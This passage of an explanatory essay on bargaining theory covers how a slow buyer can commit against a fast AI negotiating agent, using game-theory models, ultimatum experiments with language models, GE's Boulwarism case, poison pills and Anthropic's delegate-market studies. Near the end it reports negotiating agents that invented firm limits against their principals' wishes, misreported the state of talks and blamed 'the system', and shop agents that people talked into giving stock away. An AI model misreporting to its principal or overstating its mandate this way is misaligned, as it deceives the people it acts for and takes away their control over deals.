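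Ronald Coase described this problem in 1972 for a monopolist selling a durable good such as land. Buyers who expect a price cut wait for it, so the monopolist has to start low. According to the Coase conjecture, a seller that can change its price very quickly loses almost all of its monopoly power. For a buyer such as the office, the equivalent is starting at a price close to 200, the highest possible cost.

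Because the costs are evenly spread, we can calculate the outcome exactly. Suppose the office makes every offer, and each side loses a fraction k of any gain by waiting for the next offer. In the equilibrium that economists usually study, the first offer is 200 − 100·s/(1 + s) and the office's expected gain is 50·s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of k.

| Gain lost while waiting for the next offer | Wait, at a discount rate of 10% a year | First offer | Office's expected gain |
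|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No further offer | 150.0 | 25.0 |
| 10% | About a year | 176.0 | 12.0 |
| 1% | About five weeks | 190.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.01% | About nine hours | 199.0 | 0.5 |

Being slow to revise its offer therefore protects the office, because a seller that would have to wait a year for a better price has good reason to accept the current one. An hour is much too short a wait, and an office that can change its offer every 60 minutes expects a gain of about 0.2. The agent's speed makes no difference, because the agent has to wait for the office's next offer however quickly it replies. The reply-time result depended only on the ratio of the two delays, but this one depends on the length of the office's own delay relative to how much each side loses by waiting.

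An hour between revisions would be enough if the contract lost value quickly. For example, if the seller has an idle machine and a tenth of the gain disappears every hour, an hourly revision gives the office the same 12 that a yearly one gives in the table. For an ordinary contract, the office needs something more binding than a slow approval process. A price list that the board reviews once a year would partly meet that need.

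Economists have found other equilibria in this kind of game, which weaken the calculation. In these equilibria, the party making the offers holds firm because a single concession would lead everyone to expect more, so a reputation can partly substitute for a commitment. If the office can reopen talks after a refusal, its gain depends on how it binds itself, which is a separate problem.

### Refusing a profitable offer

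An offer of 101 gives the seller 1% of the surplus, and people often turn down offers like that. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982, and many others have since repeated it. Proposers usually offer 40% to 50% of the money, and responders refuse offers below 20% about half the time, even though refusing leaves them with nothing.

Some language models accept lower offers. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) had Google's Gemma-7B play the ultimatum game with pools of 2 to 10 units, 100 times for each setting. As responder, the model accepted almost any positive offer. However, offers had to be whole numbers, so the smallest positive offer was always at least 10% of the pool. Gemma-7B is also small and old by now, and it was not assigned to protect an owner's profit.

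The way an operator sets up a model can change how often it refuses offers. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B refused more unfair splits when they steered it towards sadness or disgust. They steered it both with prompts and by directly altering its internal activity. Psychologists have reported the same effects in people.

A more recent model accepted offers less readily. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment at the University of Osaka in which 78 participants bargained over 100 points with either another person or GPT-5.4. The game had up to three stages, and after a refusal the other side made the next offer. With each new stage, the first proposer's share kept 60% of its value and the responder's kept 40%. Two purely selfish players would settle at once, with 16 points for the responder.

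Fu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on every possible opening offer from 0 to 100 points, 100 times each. It accepted 30% of the time when offered 24 points, 62% at 30, 84% at 34 and 98% at 38. When it refused, it usually asked to keep 40 points in the next stage, which would have been worth only 16 after the delay, so it was turning down offers of 24 or 30 points to ask for something worth less. The prompt gave GPT-5.4 the rules of the game but no instruction on strategy, so a company's tuned agent might behave quite differently.

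These rates suggest how generous a final offer should be, although a refusal in the experiment led to a counter-offer, while refusing a true ultimatum would leave the model with nothing. If the rates carried over, the proposer would get an average of 22.8 points by offering 24 and 60.8 by offering 38. In the office's contract with a known cost of 100, that means offering about 138 instead of 101. The office would lose more than a third of its theoretical gain but still get far more than 1.6.

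Other models may respond to something besides the offer's merits. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models haggle over a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 100 times. People given the same task settled at a median of $230,000, but GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000. When the researchers changed the prompts to give one side better alternatives or more time, the models mostly failed to adjust and kept agreeing on prices near the edges of the range. An agent that responds so little to bargaining power might also fail to recognize that an offer is final.

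A slow party may also use software to deliver its final offer to a person. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 85.3% of opening offers below 50 points from another person and 86.0% from GPT-5.4, a difference well within chance. They accepted 97.6% when the model's earnings might be paid to another participant. Almost all of the model's opening offers were exactly 40 points, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a much lower offer from a machine. Fu and colleagues also cite a repeated ultimatum experiment by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks (2025), in which people refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. It is still unclear whether people treat a machine's offers differently, but an office might benefit from mentioning the people who gain from its offer.

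The agent may also refuse because its operator told it to, for example by instructing it to reject any deal that gains the seller less than 20. The office can treat this instruction as adding 20 to the seller's cost. If the real cost is again unknown and between 100 and 200, the office's best offer rises from 150 to 160, and its expected gain falls from 25 to 16. An office that doesn't know about the instruction and still offers 150 has an expected gain of 15, only 1 less than if it had known. If the operator chose the policy to force better offers, the seller has made a commitment of its own, and the outcome depends on who committed first.

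### A menu instead of a single offer

A long negotiation can reveal trades that neither side had thought of. The seller may care little about the price but a lot about the delivery date, and the office would never learn this if it sent one offer and stopped listening. Both sides can therefore lose more from a refusal to haggle than the 12.5 lost on price alone.

The office can recover much of this with a fixed menu. Suppose it can offer early payment, a longer contract or flexible delivery dates, and it prices each package so that all three are worth 50 to the office. They are worth 10, 30 and 45 to the seller, but the office doesn't know which package is worth which amount. If it offers one at random, the seller gains 28.3 on average. If it offers all three and binds itself to accept whichever the seller chooses, the seller takes the one worth 45. The total gain rises from 78.3 to 95, and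 the office doesn't have to read any counter-offers.

At these prices the seller gets the whole increase, but the office can take part of it by paying 15 less for every package. The office would then get 65 and the seller would get 30 from its favourite, still slightly more than it got on average from the random choice at the original prices. If the office instead offered a single random package at the lower price, the seller would refuse a third of the time, because it would lose 5 on the package that had been worth 10 to it. The menu also protects the office against a seller that refuses small gains. If the seller rejects any gain below 20 at the original prices, a random package yields the office an average of 33.3 and the menu yields 50.

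A menu lets the office benefit from the agent's speed. The agent can compare three packages or three thousand in a moment, and the office has already decided that it is content with any of them. But the office has to set the terms of each package carefully beforehand. If it misjudges one and makes it worth only 20 to itself, the agent may well choose that one. Riley and Zeckhauser's theorem doesn't help set these terms, because it covers only the sale of a single kind of object.

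The office still can't list a package it hasn't thought of. It can reduce this problem by inviting suggestions until a fixed date and adding the ones it likes before it finalizes the menu. The agent can send as many ideas as it wants during that period, and the office can read them at its own pace.

### General Electric's firm, fair offer

General Electric (GE) used a similar procedure with its unions for years. Judge Irving Kaufman (1969), in *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company*, traced the policy to a 1946 strike, which ended in a settlement the company later called a "debacle". Lemuel Boulware, a vice president, proposed that GE ask its local managers what employees wanted, research the cost of each benefit and put together one complete offer. GE would then advertise that offer to employees and the public much as it advertised its appliances.

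GE called the result a "fair, firm offer" and said it held nothing back for later. It was willing to change the offer if the union pointed out facts GE had overlooked, but not just because the union disagreed. Critics called the policy Boulwarism. Researchers who build negotiating software have since used the name for a different tactic, in which an agent makes most of its concessions late.

In 1960, GE negotiated with the International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers, which represented about 70,000 of its employees. GE showed the union its offer on August 29. The union asked for time to study it and suggest changes before GE publicised it, but GE agreed to delay most of the publicity by only a day. A strike began on October 2. Twenty days later the union gave in and signed on GE's terms, before it had seen the full text of the contract.

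GE's refusal to change its offer had also blocked the kind of trade that a menu of offers is meant to reveal. Four days before the strike, a union negotiator proposed letting local branches move some of the money set aside for wages into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to GE. The company's chief negotiator replied that "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". GE had refused throughout September to say what each part of its offer cost, so the union had little information with which to propose other trades.

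The union complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces American labour law, which requires employers to bargain with unions in good faith. In its 1964 decision, *General Electric Company*, the board found that GE had breached this duty by failing to provide information in time, trying to bypass the national union and deal with its local branches, presenting an accident insurance plan on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and approaching the bargaining as a whole in bad faith.

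A federal appeals court upheld the board in 1969. The court objected to GE's combination of a take-it-or-leave-it position and a publicity campaign, according to LexPlug's *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company*, a summary of the case for law students. The campaign locked the company into its first offer and belittled the union's role as the employees' representative. The court did not forbid employers to open with their best offer or require them to start with an extreme position and trade concessions.

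*Boulwareism and Good Faith Collective Bargaining*, a Michigan Law Review article written after the board's decision, said the technique seemed able to reach the same results as ordinary bargaining more efficiently. That may be true of the price, but GE's publicity, like the buying office's deposit, made any later concession harder. The court treated GE's inability to change its position as part of the offence, because it meant that nothing the union said could persuade the company.

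An ordinary buyer has no duty to bargain with its suppliers, so it can usually make a final offer and refuse to discuss it. A slow party that has a duty to bargain, such as an American employer facing a union that negotiates with the help of fast software, can still prepare a careful first offer, but it has to share the information the union needs and remain able to change its mind.

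## Automatic responses set in advance

A final offer settles the price, but the seller's agent can still act against the office after both sides sign. Suppose the agent invoices each small delivery separately and starts adding a handling fee that the contract does not allow. The office pays invoices as they arrive, so if the agent sends one a minute, it collects sixty fees before the office has worked out a reply to the first.

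The office could instead have set its payment system to hold back anything above the contract price. The system would then have withheld the first fee before anyone noticed it. This is an automatic response, an action fixed in advance that follows a stated trigger without a new decision. The office still needs an hour to think, but it does so before the agent acts.

### The parts of a rule

An automatic response needs a trigger, which is the event that sets it off, and a standard of evidence for deciding whether that event has happened. An invoice above the contract price works as a trigger because software can compare the two numbers, but "unreasonable charges" does not work because someone would have to judge what is reasonable. The office might accept a single mismatch as enough evidence, or require two in a row in case the first is a typing error.

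The rule also has to specify the response and its size. The office could withhold the extra fee, withhold the whole invoice, or stop ordering from the seller for a year. The larger responses hurt the office as well as the seller.

Finally, the office has to specify who can stop the rule, and by when. If any clerk can release a payment, the agent will write to the clerks to ask for it. If nobody can, the office has to accept every mistake, including those that appear only after circumstances change.

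Many organisations have a plan rather than an automatic response, such as "if a supplier overcharges, we will consider suspending orders". When a supplier does overcharge, someone has to decide what to do. That takes an hour, during which the supplier's agent can argue its case, and the decision may well go the agent's way. By then the organisation has lost the money, and suspending orders would cost it more without recovering the loss. An agent that foresees this has little reason not to overcharge.

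A plan lets the office use what it learns about the particular case. An automatic response doesn't, so it suits situations where the right response hardly depends on facts the office can't know yet. For example, withholding an unauthorised fee is right whether the agent added it by mistake or on purpose, but the right response to a late delivery depends much more on why it was late.

### A garrison as a tripwire

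A tripwire is strung across a path and sets off a charge when someone walks into it, so no sentry has to be awake. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling applied the idea to the Western troops stationed in West Berlin during the Cold War. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and Soviet forces could have taken it quickly, perhaps before the American government had agreed on a response. The garrison was far too small to hold them off. Schelling asked what the troops could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." An attack would kill American soldiers in its first hours, and the United States would then find it very hard to stay out.

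The garrison made up for slow deliberation because the attacker's advance would set events in motion. But the response was only partly automatic. A president would still have had to decide whether to go to war, and the soldiers' deaths would only have made it harder to do nothing. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small garrisons often fail to deter for this reason, and because they can't prevent an attacker from seizing territory quickly. The payment hold is more automatic, since the software withholds the fee whether or not anyone in the office still wants to.

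### The poison pill

A shareholder rights plan, usually called a poison pill, comes closer to a complete rule. The American lawyer Martin Lipton devised it in 1982, when a buyer could bypass a company's board, offer cash directly to shareholders and gain control within weeks. The board might need months to find a better bidder.

Under a typical plan, if a buyer acquires a set percentage of the company, often 15%, without the board's approval, every other shareholder may buy new shares at half price. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth 10 each and the buyer owns 15 of them. The other shareholders buy one new share at 5 for each of the 85 they hold. The company now has 185 shares and an extra 425 in cash, so each share is worth about 7.70. The buyer's stake falls in value from 150 to about 116, and from 15% of the company to about 8%. Most real plans let the other shareholders buy many more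 shares, which makes the buyer's loss much larger.

The board can usually cancel the rights until about ten days after the buyer crosses the trigger. The buyer can purchase a stake just below the trigger in a morning, but its speed stops mattering after that, because to go further it has to persuade the board to cancel the rights or the shareholders to elect a new board.

On April 14, 2022, Elon Musk, who already owned about 9% of Twitter, offered to buy the rest at $54.20 a share. The next day, Twitter's board adopted a poison pill with a 15% trigger. The pill gave the board time to consider the offer, but ten days later the board agreed to sell at the same price.

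Buyers almost never set off a pill deliberately. Trilogy, a software company, did so in December 2008 when it crossed the unusually low 4.99% trigger set by its rival Selectica. Selectica's board could exempt Trilogy within ten days, and it used that time to seek a truce. When that failed, the board doubled the holdings of every other shareholder, which cut Trilogy's stake from 6.7% to 3.3%.

Researchers disagree about whether shareholders benefit from pills. In *Poison or Placebo?* (1995), a large study of American companies, Robert Comment and William Schwert found that companies with pills sold for higher takeover premiums and that pills prevented few takeovers, which suggests that boards used the extra time to bargain. But Paul Malatesta and Ralph Walkling reported in 1988 that share prices fell slightly when companies announced pills. The companies that adopted them were also less profitable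 than others in their industries, and their managers owned less of the stock, as one would expect if managers used pills to protect their jobs.

The risk of entrenchment seems greatest when a buyer can't easily replace the board. Many companies have had staggered boards, where only a third of the directors face election each year, so a buyer has to win two annual elections before it can cancel the poison pill. In a 2002 study of hostile bids from 1996 to 2000, Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian found that an effective staggered board raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%. It also left the target's shareholders about 8% to 10% worse off, because higher premiums did not make up for the lost deals.

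These comparisons are hard to interpret because a board can adopt a poison pill in a day, so a company without one is almost as well protected as a company with one. Emiliano Catan's *The Insignificance of Clear-Day Poison Pills* (2019) also found that the low valuations of companies with pills mostly predated the pills.

The board's power to cancel lets it demand a better price, but also lets it turn down a good one so its members can keep their seats. This is a reason for the buying office to give the power to waive a penalty to someone who bears the loss from a bad decision. A manager who is friendly with the seller, or would be embarrassed to admit that the contract had failed, is a poor choice.

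### How large the response should be

A severe response deters more violations but costs the office more each time it uses it. Suppose a violation costs the office 50 and has a 40% chance of occurring in a given year, so the expected annual loss is 20. Threatening to suspend all orders from the seller cuts that chance to 10%, but a suspension would cost the office 100. Each year, there is also a 5% chance that the rule takes effect by mistake.

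The office now expects to lose 5 from violations (10% of 50) and 15 from its own response (15% of 100). The total is 20, the same as without the rule.

Suppose the office chooses a milder response that costs it 40 and cuts the chance of a violation only to 15%. It expects to lose 7.5 from violations and 8 from responding, for a total of 15.5. The milder rule has a net gain of 4.5, even though it allows more violations.

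In general, let L be the cost of a violation, C the cost of the response to its user, p₀ and p₁ the chances of a violation without and with the rule, and f the chance of a false alarm. If the office responds to every violation, then

net gain = L·(p₀ − p₁) − C·(p₁ + f)

| Yearly chance of a false alarm | Net gain from the response costing 100 | Net gain from the response costing 40 |
|---|---|---|
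| 0% | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 5% | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| 10% | −5.0 | 2.5 |
| 15% | −10.0 | 0.5 |

The milder response is better here even without false alarms. Moving to the severe response prevents another 5% of violations, which reduces harm by 2.5, but it adds 7 to the cost of responding when false alarms are at 5%. With these figures, the office should have no rule if the harm from a violation is below 32, the mild rule if it is between 32 and 140, and the severe rule if it is above 140.

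The mild rule is also safer if the office has overestimated how well its rule deters violations. If violations are ten percentage points more common than expected under both rules, the severe rule does worse by 15 and the mild one by 9. This matters because an office that has never dealt with the agent can only guess at these probabilities.

Requiring stricter evidence helps a severe rule more than a mild one. Suppose a second check cuts false alarms from 5% to 1% but misses a fifth of real violations, so the agent commits violations four percentage points more often. The severe rule improves from 0 to 0.8, while the mild rule falls from 4.5 to about 4.0. An office can withhold a fee after the first mismatch, but it should check again before suspending a supplier.

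Sometimes the only response available is too large. Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a party can shrink such a threat by carrying it out only with some probability. If the office can only suspend all orders, at a cost of 100, it can commit to a 40% chance of doing so after a violation. Each violation then costs it 40 on average. If the agent cares only about its average loss, this may deter it about as well as a certain response 40% of the size.

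### Negotiating through a delegate

Besides withholding a payment, software can conduct a whole negotiation within limits that its principal, the party it acts for, has set in advance. In Rubinstein's model, a software delegate that replies within a minute would by itself raise the office's share from 1.6 to 50, because both sides would then reply equally fast. The price would be 150, the same as with the office's ceiling. A lower limit could reduce the price further, to 130 in the model if the delegate really couldn't pay more than that.

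If the office sets the delegate's limit at its reservation value of 200, the agent gains a lot by finding it out. With a limit of 130, the office wants the agent to know the figure. But if the delegate can ask the office for more whenever talks stall, the agent has a strong incentive to stall them.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025 to test how well delegates bargain. Its model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting the employees. In the run whose deals the employees later honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including the purchase of a snowboard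 identical to one the employee already had.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so each difference was about 12% to 13% of that. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because Opus agents may also have picked better opportunities.

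The owners didn't notice, and rated deals made by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. A slow party that reviews its delegate's deals afterwards might also fail to see that it is losing.

Instructions made much less difference. Some employees had asked for aggressive bargaining, but Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on how often their items sold or how much they paid as buyers. As sellers, they got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, which accounted for almost all of the difference.

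Anthropic repeated the exercise with books in *Project Swap* (2026), published in September. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade on their behalf. The researchers then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish press report, 201 employees took part. Again, the model mattered more than the instructions. Agents told to be ruthless did better than more considerate ones by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus improved results by six times as much.

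The delegates' main weakness in the book market was having too little information about their owners. When Anthropic compared each delegate's ranking of ten books with its owner's, the two rankings put 61% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. A company would presumably brief its delegate for longer, but it would also have more to explain, such as which delays it can tolerate and which would stop production.

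### Opening prices and overstated limits

A slow party can set its opening price before talks begin, and that price may matter more than its delegate's negotiating style. In Anthropic's market, an Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid. A Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40 and sold it for $35. The aggressive sellers' higher asking prices are weaker evidence, since those sellers may have owned more valuable items.

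Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, found a similar pattern across seven bargaining games and eight language models. Agents that opened with more extreme offers tended to get better results. The typical correlation was 0.39, which is moderately strong but doesn't prove that the opening offers caused the better results.

The experiment mainly tested what changes when a delegate can consult its principal, played by another language model. In some runs, the agent negotiated alone, using a written description of the principal's preferences. In others, it could ask the principal questions during the talks and needed consent for the final deal. Agents that could consult a principal earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 7.0% when the principal answered questions only at the start and afterwards just told the agent to carry on.

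About half of the benefit came from a conversation that a slow party can hold before the negotiation begins. The rest required answers during the talks, and the experiment probably understates the disadvantage of giving them slowly. Pan and colleagues limited the number of turns but not the time, so a principal could have taken an hour to answer without penalty.

Delegates also claimed limits that their principals had never set. Agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed requirement in 2.92% of runs without a principal and 17.35% of runs with one. In one run, the principal explained that its target was not a strict minimum and asked the agent not to make up a firmer limit, but the agent still called the target "non-negotiable". Such claims were only weakly correlated with better results (0.08).

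An invented limit could make the office miss a beneficial deal. Suppose the office tells its delegate that it would like to pay 150 but would accept 170, and the delegate announces that 150 is final. A seller with a cost of 160 then refuses, although a price of 170 would have left the office 30 better off and the seller 10 better off.

### How firmly a limit holds

If the limit is only an instruction to a language model, the other side may be able to talk the model out of it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the older model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, and employees talked it into numerous discounts, according to Anthropic's account as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. More recently, journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded a shop agent to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's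 *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A fast opponent can keep trying this kind of persuasion very cheaply.

A delegate's reports are not always reliable either. Pan and colleagues found that agents misled their principals in 14.3% of runs, most often by misreporting the state of the talks. The rate ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent told its principal that it would make a counter-offer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system". An office that relies on its delegate's summary might therefore approve a deal that differs from the one it read about, so it should check the signed terms directly.

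The office can make a price limit much firmer by taking it out of the language model's control. *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), by the technology company Cognizant, describes the company's demonstration of a system in which agents find each other and communicate, but a conventional program handles the binding terms. The buyer gives this program a mandate, the seller submits a sealed bid, and the program checks whether the two are compatible. The buyer must then approve the deal separately before paying. Cognizant doesn't report how well the system resists a determined opponent, but an opponent can't persuade the program to accept a bid above the buyer's limit.

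Such a program checks only what someone has written down as a number or a fixed condition. If the mandate covers price but not delivery dates, the delegate could still accept 150 for parts that arrive a month late. The office therefore has to write down every term it cares about, as it did for its menu of packages.

Final approval takes the office an hour once instead of an hour in every round. To keep the limit firm, the approver should be able to reject a deal but not raise the limit. According to Realtid, Anthropic has considered having users sign a document that sets out an agent's mandate and the rules it must follow, much like a power of attorney. That could stop a delegate from exceeding its authority, but the user could presumably sign a new mandate with a higher limit the next day. A program can hold the delegate to 150 without binding the office, so the office still needs something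 like its deposit of 60.

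## Making a commitment visible, believed and binding

The office's deposit of 60 holds the price at 150 only if the agent knows about it, thinks it is real and can't get it released. The office might deposit the money and never tell the agent. It might announce a deposit that doesn't exist, and the agent might suspect this. Or the deposit might be real and well known, but the bank might return it for a small fee. The third of the six conditions, that the other side sees the commitment and believes it, therefore requires both a clear announcement and a commitment that is hard to undo.

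### When the other side sees the commitment imperfectly

In the quantity game, the slow firm gained by fixing a large output where its rival could see it. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that this gain disappears if the rival has even a slight chance of seeing the wrong output. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example, which fit two firms that each choose between two outputs. The first number in each cell is the slow firm's profit.

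| | Fast firm produces little | Fast firm produces the usual amount |
|---|---|---|
| Slow firm produces a lot | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Slow firm produces the usual amount | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the slow firm does better producing the usual amount whatever its rival does, and both earn 4. If the slow firm chooses first and the rival sees its choice, the slow firm earns 5 by producing a lot, because the rival then cuts back.

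Now suppose the fast firm relies on a report that is wrong 1% of the time, and is certain the slow firm will produce a lot. If the report shows the usual amount, the fast firm concludes that the report is wrong and still produces little. But then the slow firm can produce the usual amount and earn 6, so the fast firm was wrong to be certain. In the only equilibrium where neither firm randomises, both earn 4. The same reasoning applies even if the report is wrong one time in a million.

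van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out randomisation. The game also has an equilibrium in which the slow firm produces a lot 99% of the time. A report of the usual amount is then equally likely to be true or false, so the fast firm can't dismiss it. It produces little after about half of such reports and after every report of a large output. The slow firm averages 4.99, almost the full 5.

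Turocy finds that this equilibrium still exists when errors are much more common, as long as the report is right at least three-quarters of the time. The slow firm's average is about 4.88 when the report is 90% accurate and 4.5 when it is 75% accurate. But there is also a third equilibrium, in which the slow firm rarely produces a lot, and theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a very similar game on 142 people in Berlin, who met a new opponent in every round. When the follower always saw the leader's true choice, leaders committed in 77% of rounds. When the follower saw the wrong choice 1% of the time, they committed in 83%. With a 10% error rate, only 7 of 20 leaders committed in the first round, but 14 did by the fifth. In a separate ten-round session with the same error rate, the number rose from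 3 of 11 to 9 of 11.

Leaders kept their advantage because followers mostly trusted the report. After a report that the leader had committed, followers gave way in 196 of 212 cases. The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four levels of accuracy and reaches the same conclusion for experienced players. A slow party negotiating a single contract is more like a leader in the first round, when 10% noise discouraged most leaders from committing.

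Software that learns by trial and error may also behave differently from these participants. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, compared several ways large populations of players might gradually adjust. With noise, most of these processes could end with both firms producing the usual amount, and often that was the only possible outcome. Only one process, in which players continuously switch to an exact best response, always led to the leader's preferred outcome.

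A small cost of observing the leader can undermine commitment as much as noise does. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a little to look, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if it could see nothing. A follower that is sure what it would find won't pay to look, so the leader has no reason to commit. The effect goes away if players make some mistakes. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the follower can choose how precise a report to buy.

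The office should therefore make its deposit easy to check. It can attach a bank-signed certificate to its offer, so the agent receives the proof with the price. A person might not bother to verify the signature, but software can do it in a moment.

### How much belief an offer needs

If the agent can't check whether the office is bound, it has to guess. Suppose that if the agent holds out, an unbound office will end up paying 198.36 and a bound office will walk away. The agent gains 50 by accepting 150. By holding out, it gains 98.36 if the office is bluffing and nothing otherwise. It should therefore accept if it thinks the office is at least 49.2% likely to be bound.

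The agent would need far more confidence to accept an offer of 101, because it gives up only 1 by testing it. It would have to be 99.0% sure that the office was bound. If the agent can hold out for an hour and then still take the original offer, it loses almost nothing by testing, whatever the price. The office's commitment would survive such a test only if the deposit were genuine.

A party can also earn belief through its record. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, study a long-lived party that meets a series of opponents, each of which cares only about its own encounter. They prove that if there is some chance, however small, that the party always plays the fixed action it would most like to commit to, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient party earns at least nearly what it would get by committing first. Manea,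 in *Reputation*, contrasts this with the same game when everyone is sure the party is free to choose. In that case, a patient party may get almost any payoff above a certain minimum.

Suppose the office deals with a different seller each week, and each seller knows how the earlier talks went. At first, sellers think there is a 1% chance that the office is committed to never paying more than 150. A seller holds out for more only if it thinks the chance of a refusal is below 49.2%, so each refusal more than doubles the probability that the office is committed. After six refusals, that probability is above 70%, and the next seller accepts 150.

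More generally, if μ is the starting probability and b is the belief the offer requires, at most ln μ / ln b sellers hold out.

| Offer | Belief needed | Most sellers that hold out, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 99.0% | 450 |
| 138 | 61.4% | 9 |
| 150 | 49.2% | 6 |
| 170 | 28.8% | 3 |

Building this reputation is cheap for an office that haggles badly. It would have gained only 1.64 per contract by giving in, so six refusals cost it less than 10, while the first sale at 150 is worth 50. Demanding 101 would eventually be worth more per contract, but a buyer might never get through 450 failed negotiations.

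Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs changes when the two sides don't move at the same time, because opponents may not see what the party would have done. Suppose the office wants to be known for paying a bonus to sellers that deliver early. If no seller expects the bonus, none delivers early, and the office never shows that it would pay.

### One patient opponent instead of many

The argument is weaker when the office faces the same seller repeatedly. A seller with a single contract to win accepts 150 once it is fairly sure the office is bound. If it expects a contract every month, it can accept losing one sale to find out whether the office really is bound.

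Suppose that an office that gives in once will always give in afterwards, and that the seller is 90% sure this office will never pay more than 150. If the seller holds out, it has a 90% chance of losing 50, for an expected loss of 45, and a 10% chance of gaining an extra 48.36 on this contract and every later one. With only one contract at stake, the expected gain is about 4.84, so the seller should not hold out. With ten, it rises to 48.36, which is more than the expected loss, so holding out is worthwhile.

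The seller may also want a reputation for refusing anything below 190, and then both sides can keep refusing while each waits for the other to give in. In 1997, Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas showed that the original result can fail badly in games where both sides want the same outcome. If the two sides are equally patient and the chance of real commitment is small, a party that might be committed to that outcome can still end up with almost the worst payoff it could guarantee itself.

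Software makes it less clear which case applies. If forty sellers use agents from the same company, those agents may share what they learn about the office, which would spread the office's reputation faster. Sharing would also let the company sacrifice one seller's contract to test the office for the other thirty-nine, although the seller that lost the sale would have good reason to object.

### What it costs to back out

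A commitment can be strong without being absolute. Muthoo (2009), in *Commitment Tactics*, quotes Schelling on union officials who convince their members that only an incompetent negotiator would get much less than $2 an hour. The officials could still sign for $1.60, but they might lose their jobs. Management knows this, so it has to take the demand more seriously.

A party's revocation cost is what it loses by backing out of a commitment. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), both sides announce the share they want and can later accept less at a cost. If their demands are incompatible, the model divides the surplus according to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains after those costs. Muthoo proves that, under certain assumptions, there is only one equilibrium, in which a party's share rises with its marginal revocation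 cost, the cost of conceding one more unit.

Suppose each unit conceded costs the office an extra k₁ and the agent an extra k₂. The office's share of the surplus is then

(1 + k₁) / (2 + k₁ + k₂)

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, replaces the Nash solution with a single final decision. If the demands clash, each side either sticks to its own or accepts the other's. This version has a range of equilibria, which shifts in a party's favour as that party's revocation cost rises.

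| Office's cost per unit conceded | Agent's cost per unit conceded | Office's share in Muthoo's model | Office's range in Dutta's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 33%–67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 60%–80% |
| 9 | 1 | 83% | 82%–91% |
| 9 | 9 | 50% | 47%–53% |

If both sides make their commitments harder to break by the same amount, neither gains. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) points out that talks can also stall or collapse when both sides have made commitments that are hard to break.

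These models treat the two sides as equally quick. Rubinstein's result gives the office only 1/61 of the surplus, and we can include that disadvantage by weighting the Nash solution 60 to 1 in the agent's favour. If the agent has no revocation cost, the office then needs a k₁ of 59 to get half the surplus, which means it would have to lose 59 units for every unit it conceded.

A deposit gives the same protection more cheaply. The office forfeits all 60 at the first cent above 150, so the full penalty applies at the point where the agent would begin to push, and the office never risks more than 60.

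### Reopening the deal after a refusal

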